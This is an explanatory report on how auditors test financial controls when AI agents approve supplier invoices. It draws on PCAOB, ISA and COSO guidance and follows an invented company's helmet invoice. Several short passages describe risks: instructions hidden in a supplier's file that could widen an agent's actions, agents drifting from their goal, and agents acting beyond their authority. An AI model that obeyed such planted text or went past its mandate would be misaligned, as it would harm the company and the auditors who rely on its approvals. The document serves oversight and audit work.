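# Auditing business processes in which AI agents take part

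## What an audit of controls tests, and how an AI agent changes it

An audit of controls examines the steps a company uses to keep its transactions correct and authorized. A control is a step that prevents errors or misuse, or detects them in time to correct them. For example, a clerk can prevent errors by comparing a supplier's invoice with the order before approving it, and a manager can detect them by checking last month's payments for duplicates. Controls matter to auditors because a large company records too many transactions to check one at a time. If the controls worked, the auditor can rely on the records they produced and check fewer transactions directly.

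Some companies now give part of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out several steps towards a goal and act on other software. In accounts payable, the department that handles suppliers' invoices, an agent can read an invoice, look up the order, approve the invoice and enter it in the books. The auditor still has to find out whether the controls make sense and whether they worked all year. But the usual methods were developed for clerks and for software with fixed rules, which both work differently from agents.

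### Who audits controls, and how

The external auditor is an independent firm that gives an opinion on the company's financial statements. For many companies listed in the United States, it also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the controls that provide reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. The internal auditor works for the company and may look into anything that concerns the board, including waste and breaches of policy that don't affect the financial statements.

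The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), allows the external auditor to use internal auditors' work, to a degree that depends on their competence and objectivity. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the external auditor has to do first-hand. An internal audit team that helped configure an invoice agent would presumably rate poorly on objectivity when testing that agent.

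Auditors test a control's design and its operation separately. Design effectiveness means that the control would work if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness means that people did so throughout the audit period. For example, a company may require a manager to approve every payment above 10,000 euros. If the same manager can also add new suppliers to the system, the design is poor, because one person could invent a supplier and approve payments to it. If the design is sound but an assistant used the manager's password to approve payments while the manager was on holiday in August, the control failed in operation.

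The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The weakest is inquiry, where the auditor asks clerks how they match invoices to orders and delivery notes. Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. Observation produces more evidence because the auditor watches the clerks do the matching. Next is inspection, where the auditor looks at documents the work produced, such as an initialed match report. The strongest is reperformance, where the auditor repeats the comparison with the same invoice, order and delivery note. Auditors often start with a walkthrough, following a single transaction from its origin to the financial records. They use the same documents and systems as the staff and ask people questions along the way.

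Auditors do all this testing to check particular claims in the accounts, which they call assertions. For invoices, the important ones are occurrence and completeness. Occurrence means that a recorded transaction took place. If the ledger shows an invoice for 3,900 euros of printer paper and no paper came, that entry fails on occurrence. Completeness means that every transaction that took place is recorded. The accounts fail on completeness if a supplier delivered cable worth 2,400 euros on 20 December, but its invoice sat unopened in a shared mailbox and nothing about the delivery reached the ledger before the year ended.

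The auditor tests occurrence by tracing ledger entries back to deliveries, and completeness by tracing deliveries forward to the ledger. An agent can cause an occurrence error by approving a bill for goods that never came, or a completeness error by skipping an attachment it could not open. A search through the agent's approvals will find only the first kind of error.

### One invoice, with clerks and with an agent

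The worked examples from here on use one invented company, which receives 120,000 supplier invoices a year. One invoice, for 200 safety helmets, comes to 4,060 euros. The company had ordered 200 helmets at 20 euros each, or 4,000 euros in all, and the warehouse recorded receiving 200. The other 60 euros are a delivery charge, equal to 1.5% of the order.

The company's agent works under a mandate, a written statement of what an agent may do, on whose behalf, within what limits and under what conditions. It may approve an invoice only if the invoice is for 5,000 euros or less, matches the order and the delivery within 2%, and comes from a listed supplier whose bank details have not changed. It passes all other invoices to a person. Over the year, the agent approved 96,000 invoices itself and passed on 24,000. The company changed the agent twice in that time.

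| Step | With clerks and fixed rules | With the agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | A clerk types the details into the accounting system | The agent reads the file and creates the record | Starts |
| Matching | The system compares invoice, order and delivery under a fixed 2% rule | The agent finds the order and the delivery and compares them | Checks |
| Approval | A second clerk approves | The agent approves | Approves |
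| Ledger entry | The system posts the invoice to the account the clerk chose | The agent chooses the account and posts the invoice | Records |
| Payment | A treasury employee releases the weekly payments | A treasury employee releases the weekly payments | Nothing |

The helmets meet every condition, so the agent approves the invoice without anyone in accounts payable seeing it. Suppose the supplier wrote "hard hats, white" where the order has "safety helmets". A clerk would readily accept the match, but a fixed rule that compared descriptions would reject the invoice. The agent treats the two as the same thing, which is a large part of why a company would want one, but in doing so it makes a small judgment that a person used to make.

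The table also shows one system starting, approving and recording the same transaction. Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or system can both start and approve the same transaction. The old process followed this rule by using two clerks. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (Uniqus Consultech, 2026) warns that an agent coordinating a whole process can hold initiation, authorization, recording and custody together unless the architecture prevents it. In the invented company, only custody, the power to release money, stays with a person.

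Uniqus Consultech describes a safer arrangement for payables, in which the agent proposes a match and independent matching and tolerance checks release the routine items. In the invented company, the agent itself applies the conditions of its mandate. If the accounting system enforced the 5,000-euro limit and the 2% rule instead, the auditor could test both as ordinary automated controls, which would remove much of the difficulty. Some would remain, because the system can compare two amounts only after something has matched the invoice to an order.

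How much an agent changes the audit depends on how many people are left in the process. BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, guidance from an accounting firm, follows an invoice through three versions of a workflow. In the traditional version, a preparer writes the journal entry and a reviewer posts it. In the second, AI drafts the entry, the preparer checks and submits it, and a reviewer posts it. Two people still check the entry, and BDO thinks a traditional audit approach may often be enough. In the third, AI drafts and submits the entry, and only the reviewer is left. The AI has become the preparer, and the auditor may have to test whether the automated control works. The process for the 96,000 invoices has less human involvement than any of these, since nobody reviews them before they reach the ledger.

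### What the usual tests take for granted

**A program with fixed rules gives the same output for the same input.** It treats the last invoice of the year exactly as it treated the first. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one, provided that the general IT controls (those over access to systems, changes to them and their operation) work. That expectation is reasonable for a program with fixed rules, but a language model can give different results for the same or very similar invoices. COSO, the body behind the most common US control framework, has issued guidance on generative AI. *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, an article on that guidance by Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner, describes a shift from predictable outputs to probabilistic models with variable results.

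This weakens the auditor's strongest test, which is to rerun a transaction. Someone who reruns the helmet invoice in February may get a refusal where the agent approved in June, and the refusal alone does not show whether the control failed in June. Testing a single item, as auditors customarily do with automated controls, is also no longer enough. Uniqus Consultech argues that a good workflow can contain the variation by using fixed rules for calculations and independent review for matters of judgment. That seems right, but these measures are then a further control, and the company has to produce evidence that they worked.

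**A user account stands for a person.** When the ledger shows an approval under a clerk's account, the auditor infers that the clerk gave it and checks that the clerk had the authority to do so. Under the PCAOB's standard, testing how a control operates includes checking whether "the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". For 96,000 invoices, no person performed the control. The agent's authority has to come from the mandate, and the closest substitute for competence is a record of how the agent performed in tests. The routine review of access rights is also less useful because, as Uniqus Consultech points out, a list of those rights does not by itself show what an agent can do through its tools.

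**A human approval does not prove that someone reviewed the invoice.** Nobody reviewed the 96,000, as the process design makes clear. It is less clear whether anyone reviewed the 24,000 invoices that went to people. Each has a human approval, but the clerk may have had the agent's summary and recommendation on the screen and clicked within seconds. Uniqus Consultech writes that if the approval is only a quick check, the agent has in effect made the judgment. Managers also signed piles of unread invoices before there were agents, but an agent can supply a fluent reason for each one, which makes an unread approval look much like a careful one.

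An auditor who tests a process in May and again in November assumes that it stayed the same in between. That is defensible with conventional software, because changes arrive in approved, dated releases. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompts (the written instructions it works from), its configuration, its tools and the data it draws on, and several of these can change without a managed release. The invented company knows of two changes, so it ran at least three versions of the agent in one year. If the model's supplier also updated the model without notice, there were more.

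The number of versions the auditor must test depends on the opinion. The US opinion on ICFR covers controls as they stand at the end of the year, so the PCAOB lets the auditor skip superseded controls if their replacements meet the same objectives and have run long enough to test. The financial statements cover all twelve months, so an auditor who wants to rely on the controls when auditing them may have to test the earlier versions too.

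### Software robots and agents

Companies automated invoice processing well before language models. Software robots (robotic process automation) follow a script through the same screens a clerk would use, copying fields from one place to another and pressing "approve" if the amounts agree. The first assumption above still holds for these robots, because a robot given the same invoice twice does the same thing both times. If it finds "hard hats" where its script requires "safety helmets", it stops.

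Auditors already had to stop assuming that an account stands for a person and that an approval means someone looked when companies began using robots. Their method for robots is to find the robot's account, restrict it, test the script and control changes to the script. This is only a partial answer for agents, because it works when the script determines everything the robot does. An auditor who reads the line that sets the limit at 5,000 euros knows what the robot will do with an invoice for 5,001. An agent's prompt may contain the same limit in plain English, but the model will only probably follow it. Text in the invoice can also affect what the agent does. Uniqus Consultech warns that instructions hidden in a supplier's file could expand the agent's actions. A robot would copy the same instructions into a field as text.

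Professional opinion differs a little on how much weight to give the distinction between AI and standard automation. The American Institute of CPAs published a practice aid for auditors in October 2026 that covers the distinction and how it may affect the auditor's risk assessment, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). BDO puts more stress on continuity. Whether the tool is a script, a query or an AI system, BDO asks if it assists a preparer who then reviews the result, or if the company relies on the tool itself. That is the right place to start, and it would sort the 96,000 invoices correctly. It does not help much with testing the tool, because an auditor can read a script from end to end but can't read a language model that way.

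### How many companies use agents in finance

Nobody seems to know precisely how much finance work AI agents do. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that 5% of finance teams used agents to manage cash flow in October 2026, down from 6% a year earlier, while the share using any generative AI for it rose from 16% to 80%. A survey for Maximor, a company that sells finance technology, suggests far greater use. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* reports that 51% of the chief financial officers surveyed said agents handled between a quarter and a half of their accounting and finance work, and another 27% said between a half and three-quarters. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the survey covered 100 officers at companies with revenue of 50 to 500 million dollars.

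Some of the gap comes from the questions. Moving cash is among the last tasks a treasurer would hand over to an agent, while "tasks managed by agents" can cover almost anything with a language model in it. A vendor's survey should also be given less weight. Larger surveys exist, but they mostly don't measure use. Deloitte's *Finance Trends*, for example, measured comfort with agents among 1,434 finance leaders, surveyed in spring 2026, at companies with revenue of at least a billion dollars. It found that 77% were comfortable with agents making some decisions autonomously and 14% with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions.

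Deloitte measured AI use in its previous survey, *Global Finance Trends 2026*, which polled 1,326 finance leaders in spring 2025. According to Food Logistics' *5 Trends to Impact Finance Leaders in 2026*, 63% were actively using AI in finance, and 14% of those had fully integrated agents, or about 9% of the whole sample. The data is now a year and a half old.

Accounts payable is probably ahead of the rest of finance in using AI. In July 2026, *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 67% of finance teams used AI in accounts payable, though only 39% had built the operating model to do so at scale. A 2026 Bain & Company survey of 102 respondents found that AI gave the best results in transactional work such as purchasing and payment, and that about 60% of finance organizations were still in pilots or limited production. Both sources cover AI in general rather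 than agents specifically, and neither counts transactions, so they don't show how many invoices agents approved last year without human review.

Companies' own records may not fill the gap. In KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders in 20 countries, only 29% said their organizations track where their use of AI in finance fails, and 42% said their organizations are fully ready for an auditor to examine the finance processes that use AI.

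## What professional standards and guidance require

No auditing standard now in force deals specifically with AI agents in a company's own processes, so auditors work from general standards and a growing amount of guidance on AI. Only the standards are binding. The PCAOB can fine auditors who break its standards or bar them from auditing listed companies, but it can't punish anyone simply for ignoring guidance.

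Audit firms use AI in their own work, for example to summarize contracts or pick out odd journal entries. Much of the guidance, from several bodies, is about how to do that safely, and it is of limited help to an auditor who has to test a client's invoice agent.

### Binding standards in the United States

AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard on audits of internal control over financial reporting, dates from 2007 but covers AI agents that process invoices, because it applies to such controls regardless of who or what carries them out.

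AS 2301, which covers the auditor's response to the risk of misstatements, requires evidence that a control worked before the auditor relies on it. According to CalCPA, the California accountants' society, an amendment that applies to audits of 2026 covers auditors who use software to analyze transactions in detail. They must investigate the items the software flags and decide whether those items point to misstatements or control deficiencies. For example, if the auditor's program compares all 96,000 approved invoices with the orders and finds 310 that differ by more than 2%, the auditor must determine whether the accounts are wrong, the control failed, or both.

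The change to AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, probably matters more for agents. Its new paragraph .10A covers electronic information that the company received from outside and gives to the auditor, such as a supplier's invoice in a PDF file. The PCAOB explains that auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company receives, maintains and processes it. They must also test either the information or the controls over it. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies it first applies to the 2026 audit.

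In the invented company, the agent opens the supplier's file and creates the record, so it is part of the process the auditor has to understand. Suppose the helmet supplier bills 4,600 euros and the agent reads 4,060. The order was for 4,000 euros, so the misread amount would fall within the 2% tolerance and the agent would approve the invoice. An auditor who saw only the record would find nothing wrong. The auditor needs the original file, or evidence that some control catches misreadings. CalCPA adds that auditors who test controls must include any relevant general IT controls. The PCAOB does not prescribe which procedures to use or how many items to test.

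### International standards

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). The IAASB can't enforce them, but many countries outside the United States have adopted them, and national regulators enforce them there. The ISAs don't require a separate opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The auditor studies controls to plan and carry out the audit of the financial statements.

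ISA 315 requires the auditor to understand the company's information system, identify the risks that come from its use of IT, and identify the general IT controls that address them. An appendix mentions artificial intelligence as an emerging technology the auditor may need to consider in this work, so the standard can cover an AI agent that processes invoices without a new rule.

ISA 315 also states that when software processes routine transactions with little or no human involvement, checking the transactions alone may not produce enough evidence. When it does not, ISA 330 requires the auditor to test the controls. It is debatable whether this applies to the 96,000 invoices, because the warehouse records deliveries separately from the agent and an auditor could check many of the invoices against those records. Services such as consulting or software subscriptions may have no such records,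 so the auditor would find it harder to avoid testing the agent.

ISA 500, the general standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to consider whether information produced by the company is reliable enough for their purposes. This includes obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete where necessary. An agent log is information of this type.

Two of these three standards are under revision. On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026) released draft revisions of ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520, which covers analytical procedures. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence intended for a digital environment, and puts more emphasis on the purpose of each audit procedure. Comments on the evidence standard, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (IAASB, 2026), are due by 15 December 2026. The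 IAASB aims to issue the final standards in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The existing text therefore governs audits of 2026 and almost certainly of 2027 too.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO is a joint venture of five professional associations. The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) against a recognized framework. COSO's 2013 framework is widely used, so this requirement gives it considerable practical force. COSO's publication on generative AI, released on 23 February 2026, does not have the same standing. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) recommends treating it as an addition to the framework, not as a prescriptive rulebook.

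COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) keeps all 17 of the framework's principles and explains how each applies to generative AI. Under principle 3, on responsibility, every AI tool needs a named owner with the authority to change it. Under principle 9, on significant changes, companies should reassess the risks before a new prompt or a vendor's model update affects operations. Under principle 11, on general controls over technology, models and their settings need the same access and change controls as other IT assets.

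COSO also sorts uses of AI into eight capability types:

- data extraction
- data transformation
- transaction processing and reconciliation
- workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution
- judgment and forecasting
- monitoring
- knowledge retrieval
- human–AI collaboration

The invoice agent belongs to at least three of them because it extracts data from invoices, processes transactions (COSO's example is matching supplier invoices to purchase orders), and carries out several steps with little human input.

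The expectations for transaction processing are fairly concrete, and the invented company would not meet all of them.

| COSO's expectation | The invented company |
|---|---|
| Define who may post entries, by role | The mandate covers approvals but not the choice of ledger account |
| Separate configuring the AI from reviewing its work | Whoever edits the agent's prompt should not review the invoices it passes on |
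| Post automatically only above a validated confidence threshold | The mandate limits amounts and mismatches but has no such threshold |
| Have several people approve each configuration change | Both of the year's changes need a record of who approved them |
| Redo some reconciliations by hand | Staff should match some of the 96,000 invoices again |
| Check stability after each change | The company should have done this twice |

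COSO is less helpful on autonomous task execution, the type that describes agents directly. It asks for a responsible process steward, simulations before any change to how work is routed, approval of such changes by several people, and later audits of where the work went. Nearly all of this concerns which person or queue receives a task. In COSO's example, a system assigns a control test to a junior employee because someone mislabeled the employee's expertise. An agent that approves invoices raises other problems, such as which tools it may call and on whose authority it acts. COSO warns elsewhere that agents bring "authorization risks" and "excessive agency", but it offers few specific controls for them.

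When management relies on an AI system's output to show that a control works, COSO expects a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, and a clear rationale for any sampling.

### The SEC's reminders

The SEC has so far preferred reminders to prescriptive rules on AI in financial reporting. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant there, told a conference on 4 June 2026 that the pace of change and the variety of tools made it hard to write anything prescriptive, as the journalist Soyoung Ho (2026) reported in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. Dusza instead asked whether management knows which AI its outside service providers use, what assurance it gets from them, and how often it updates its risk assessment now that employees at every level can build AI tools. He acknowledged that some of the questions have no definitive answer yet.

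The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued the formal reminders in a statement on 3 December 2026. The statement's title, given in Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), ends with "The Guiding Principles Still Hold". "Super intelligence" here means AI. President Trump had said a few days earlier that the SEC planned to make the term mandatory, according to Bramwell's *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* (2026).

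A Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), summarizes the SEC's warning about AI risks in financial reporting. Management remains responsible for the financial statements and internal control, and can't pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. Companies should govern AI tools through their existing control frameworks. People should review more of a system's work until its reliability is well established. Hohl accepts that companies may gradually stop checking every output as it appears, but says they must keep human oversight.

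This seems to allow 96,000 unreviewed approvals, provided the company first had good evidence that the agent was reliable and kept monitoring it afterwards. A company that switched the agent on in January and didn't check the results until December would be in a weak position. Such statements don't create new rules, but companies and auditors will find it hard to argue that they had no warning.

### Guidance from professional bodies

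The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the auditing standards for US companies that are not listed, but its practice aid of October 2026 is not one of those standards. According to Bacudo, the first of the aid's two parts covers companies' use of AI and the second covers auditors' use. Auditors should find out early how far the company relies on AI, both directly in accounting and indirectly through other departments. An AI agent that places orders for the purchasing department would be an indirect case, because the accounts payable agent later matches invoices to those orders.

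The first part is incomplete. Bacudo reports that the AICPA plans to expand it with fuller advice on how to judge audit evidence from a company that uses AI, and how to assess the risk that such a company's accounts are materially wrong. An auditor dealing with an invoice agent probably needs the most help with these two subjects. The AICPA has also published guidance on how AI at a service organization affects SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor reports on that organization's controls. This guidance is relevant if a vendor runs the agent.

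Financial Executives International (2026), an association of senior finance executives, announced its *AI Framework: Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* on 25 June. In *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents audit firms, recommended the framework to audit committees as a guide to using AI in financial reporting while keeping internal control over that reporting effective. The CAQ also warned of "invisible AI" that arrives inside ordinary accounting software. Because the framework comes from the people whose controls auditors test, an auditor can use it to see how a company designed its controls but should not use it to decide how much evidence is enough.

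Internal auditors have separate standards. The Institute of Internal Auditors, one of COSO's five sponsors, publishes the Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025. They bind the institute's members and the audit departments that commit to them, but they are not law. They are also general and include no tests for AI agents. The institute also publishes a voluntary framework for auditing AI, and ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, offers a voluntary AI audit toolkit.

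### The British guidance on auditors' tools

On 30 March 2026 Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which it described as the first such guidance from any audit regulator in the world. Despite its broad title, the guidance is about using AI in audit engagements, not about auditing a client's agents. It is written for the technical teams inside audit firms that build such tools. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the human auditor stays accountable.

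Parts of the FRC guidance are still useful by analogy. It explains that an agent can drift from its goal over a long task, as the system compresses the original instruction to save space. An invoice agent that handles a long batch in one run could lose the condition about bank details in this way. The auditor might therefore want to check invoices from late in a batch as well as early ones. But that is the auditor's own inference, and the guidance places no duty on the company or on whoever tests its controls.

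### The dispute over new rules

All the binding standards above are technology-neutral, meaning they set out what the auditor must establish whatever the technology involved. The IAASB appears to intend to keep its standards that way. Acts Online's *IAASB Proposes Revisions to Core International Standards on Auditing* (2026) lists technology-neutral principles among the main elements of the new drafts. Regulators and audit firms disagree about whether technology-neutral standards are enough.

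Christina Ho, then a member of the PCAOB's board, argued in November 2025 that audit firms needed clear, principle-based guidance on validating AI models, documenting their use and controlling quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). In a speech the same autumn, the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member warned that if firms can't tell whether an AI procedure satisfies the standards, they may go back to manual methods that work less well but feel safer during an inspection. The speaker wanted the PCAOB to test draft standards with the people affected before adopting them, and to train its inspectors in AI. Ho has since left the board and now thinks the AICPA should listen more to technology companies, Cohn (2026) reported in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*.

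Many audit firms also want help, though not necessarily new rules. When the PCAOB's new leadership asked in 2026 for views on its priorities, the Texas Society of CPAs proposed a "rapid response" group to issue timely guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The accounting firm RSM asked inspectors to consider whether auditors used sound judgment, not just whether they met documentation formalities. The board's investor advisory group focused instead on auditors based in China and the expansion of private capital, while the US housing finance regulator cited fraud risks, complex valuations and management's review of controls.

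On the other side, Dusza argues that a detailed rule would soon be out of date. SEC chair Paul Atkins has said more generally: "Prescriptive mandates are not the answer to every emerging technology." Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* shows that Atkins was talking about what companies disclose to investors, so the remark is only indirect evidence of the SEC's view on auditing. Many audit firms believe the existing standards already let them use AI, although CalCPA points out that the PCAOB has never formally confirmed this.

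The history of paragraph .10A is a fair test of both positions. The PCAOB adopted it in June 2024, after commenters had asked for guidance on how to apply it. In July 2025 the CAQ (2025) complained that no guidance had appeared and that conversations with PCAOB staff were no substitute. The PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement that September. In October its staff published *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (PCAOB, 2025), which are not rules and don't have the board's approval. So the PCAOB did eventually provide the explanation that a neutral standard needed, without rewriting the standard. But this took more than fifteen months, even though the subject was ordinary electronic files, and the invented company changed its agent twice in twelve months.

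The case for new binding rules on companies' agents looks weak, because nothing in AS 2201 or ISA 330 stops an auditor from testing an agent properly. Auditors lack a shared idea of what a proper test looks like, so there seems to be a strong case for publishing worked examples quickly. Most of the pressure for guidance, including both autumn speeches, is about auditors' own tools, and guidance on those might not make the 96,000 invoices any easier to audit.

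The PCAOB may still act. Over the summer it asked for comments on its standard-setting agenda and strategic goals, and CalCPA reports that the office of the PCAOB's chief auditor is setting up a formal process for consulting it on novel AI questions.

### What no standard-setter or regulator has specified

Hohl ties the amount of human review to an agent's proven reliability, but the reported summary gives no figure for how reliable an agent must be before people stop reviewing its work. The invented company might decide that one wrong approval in a thousand is good enough, which would mean 96 in the year. Its auditor has no official benchmark for accepting or rejecting that threshold.

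**Which changes turn an agent into a new control.** COSO expects companies to reassess risks after a significant change, and auditors already know what to do when a company replaces one control with another. Nobody has settled whether a reworded prompt or a vendor's minor model update creates a new control. If such small changes count, the invented company could have had a dozen controls in a year when it thought it had three.

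When an AI agent approves a transaction without a person, no auditing standard sets out what the record must contain to serve as evidence of the approval, or who should keep it. COSO does list items worth recording. The EU AI Act requires logging, but only for high-risk systems, and an agent that processes invoices would not normally be one. Existing standards on sampling also don't specify how many of these approvals to test.

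COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure "may need to evolve" for systems that are right most of the time, with companies setting tolerances for several measures at once, but it doesn't propose any values. Until someone proposes values, one audit firm could treat 96 wrong approvals as the normal error of a working control and another could treat them as a deficiency, and both could say they had followed the standards.

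## Finding the agents and fixing what each may do

Auditors can only test the agents they know about, and many companies can't produce a full list. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), which draws on what controllers and chief accounting officers tell the firm, describes a "completeness gap". Most finance departments can manage the AI they know about but have no reliable way to account for everything in use, including workflows that employees build to save time. External auditors now ask companies whether AI is used in financial reporting, in some cases every quarter, and finance executives find it hard to certify that it isn't.

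Not every agent matters to the audit. Uniqus Consultech would bring an agent within internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) if it does any of the following:

- performs or supports a control
- produces information that a control relies on
- starts, authorizes or records a transaction
- changes master data, meaning standing records such as the supplier list
- can affect a significant account or disclosure

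An agent that writes up meeting notes stays out. One that updates suppliers' bank details comes in, even if it never handles an invoice.

### Searching for undeclared agents

The easiest way to find agents is to ask people. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) suggests questioning process owners and the staff who know what the company spends on software and cloud services. It also suggests asking the personnel department about new posts such as prompt engineer, and reading system diagrams and records of program changes. Its most useful suggestion is to ask the heads of technology and internal audit how they would know if AI tools were in use. If they rely on staff to file requests, the inventory will miss any tools used without one.

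For an audit of financial statements, the accounting system is probably the best place to look next, because an agent can change the accounts only by writing to that system or by influencing a person who does. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three ways agents connect to the system, and the table adds a fourth case in which the agent doesn't connect to it.

| How the agent reaches the accounts | Where to look | Why a search may miss it |
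|---|---|---|
| As a feature of the accounting software | History of settings, vendor's release notes | It may post under a general system account |
| Through the screens that employees use | Sign-in and activity records | It may use an employee's account |
| Through an interface for programs (an API) | Lists of service accounts and interface keys, which identify software rather than people | Several programs may share one key |
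| Through a person who copies its results | Walkthroughs, spending records | It has no account in the system |

Suppose 61 accounts created, approved or changed payables records in the invented company during the year. Fifty-two belong to employees, six run the software's own scheduled jobs, one connects to the bank and one belongs to the invoice agent. Nobody in accounts payable recognizes the remaining account. IT traces its key to an analyst in purchasing, whose script uses a language model to read suppliers' emails and update their contact and bank details. The company therefore has at least two agents in payables, although its inventory lists only one.

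The 52 employee accounts are also worth checking, because an agent may sign in as the person who set it up. Hundreds of entries between two and three in the morning suggest that software made them, but the auditor still has to inspect the software to tell whether it is an agent or an ordinary software robot.

Agents built into accounting software are easy to overlook because the company may never have bought them separately. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a company switching on a vendor's agent must assess the risk and decide who manages it, and that the vendor's standard SOC 1 report may not cover the agent. KPMG also asks whether the company keeps an inventory of the products in which employees can create agents. Such an inventory seems useful because a company will struggle to list every agent its staff might build but can probably list the few products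 they could build one in.

The auditor can fill some of the gaps by searching the supplier ledger and employees' expense claims for companies that sell AI services. This search won't reveal an AI feature included in an existing licence or a free model on someone's laptop.

Walkthroughs are the best chance of finding an agent that only advises people. For example, a clerk showing the auditor how an accrual gets into the ledger may open a chat window with the agent halfway through. The auditor needs the walkthrough anyway, because auditors must understand the flow of transactions before they can choose which controls to test (CAQ 2019, summarizing a PCAOB alert).

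A software inventory of employees' computers can miss home-made agents. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that an inventory lists installed products, but a home-made script has no installer and appears only as the Python program that runs it. They built a Windows detector that checks which programs connect to which AI services, and tested it on one workstation. It found each of 12 synthetic agents in most runs and flagged none of the look-alikes, which were the same programs connecting to non-AI services. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every look-alike.

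However, the detector caught an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. It scans once an hour, so if the scans fall on the hour, a script that runs for two minutes at ten past six every Friday could go undetected all year. It also can't detect agents that run entirely in the cloud, as an invoice agent well might.

### Checking the company's own inventory

COSO recommends an inventory of all active and planned uses of generative AI, with periodic scans or surveys to find unofficial ones. Each entry should give the owner, objective, importance, data sources, model, deployment type, version, change log and the systems the use depends on. Deloitte would also link each use to the business processes, assertions and key controls it affects, and would include AI at service organizations.

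The auditor can test this list in both directions, as with the ledger. Working from the list to the systems, the auditor checks that each agent exists and has the stated owner and version. *Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)*, a community testing guide for companies that use Microsoft's software, gives typical errors, including owners who have left, "decommissioned" agents that still respond to calls, and agents whose model or connections changed without anyone reconfirming the entry.

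The auditor starts from the systems and checks that every service account, interface key, enabled vendor feature and AI supplier's bill leads to an entry in the inventory. The analyst's script has no entry. The auditor also asks who reads the inventory, because KPMG's finance leaders often find it easier to build one than to staff the team that reviews it.

No search proves that an inventory of agents is complete. The check on accounts comes closest, because the auditor can obtain a list of every account that wrote to the ledger. For agents that only advise people, the auditor has to rely on walkthroughs and honest answers.

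### Deciding which agents need full evidence

Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting based only on the AI's output. In its example where management does not rely on the AI, the AI suggests the matches, but the control owner repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review.

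When a company relies on an agent, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. The company has to keep records of the prompt, configuration, model version and how it resolved exceptions, along with enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. If the company does not rely on the agent, the evidence may be proportionately lighter.

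| Use of AI | Does the company rely on it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent, 96,000 approvals of its own | Yes, because nobody repeats the match | Full |
| Invoice agent, 24,000 invoices passed to people | Yes if clerks accept its comparison, no if they compare the documents themselves | Full, unless testing shows that clerks do the comparison |
| Analyst's script | Yes, unless someone confirms each new bank account with the supplier | Full for bank details |
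| Agent that drafts emails asking suppliers for missing invoices, which clerks edit and send | No | An inventory entry and a brief check |

COSO wrote the definition for controls, and the analyst's script isn't one. But the invoice agent checks bank details against a list that the script can change, so it would be unwise to treat the script less strictly than a control. The word "sample" in COSO's second example is also too loose. If a clerk rechecked 50 of the 24,000 invoices, the company might seem to have stopped relying on the agent, but it would still depend on the agent for the other 23,950. The auditor should ask whether the sample could support a conclusion by itself.

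KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) calls AI reliance an "emerging topic" and says COSO focuses on what a reliable state requires without prescribing how to achieve it.

### The mandate as the yardstick

Once the auditor knows which agents matter, they need to find out what each one was allowed to do. They can rely on a mandate for this only if someone with authority gave it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate, at minimum, as a record that the principal (the person or organization the agent acts for) creates by an act of authorization and can revoke. A setting that only tunes an existing service doesn't qualify. By that test, a vendor's default settings are not a mandate, and a limit that a developer typed into a prompt without approval shouldn't count either.

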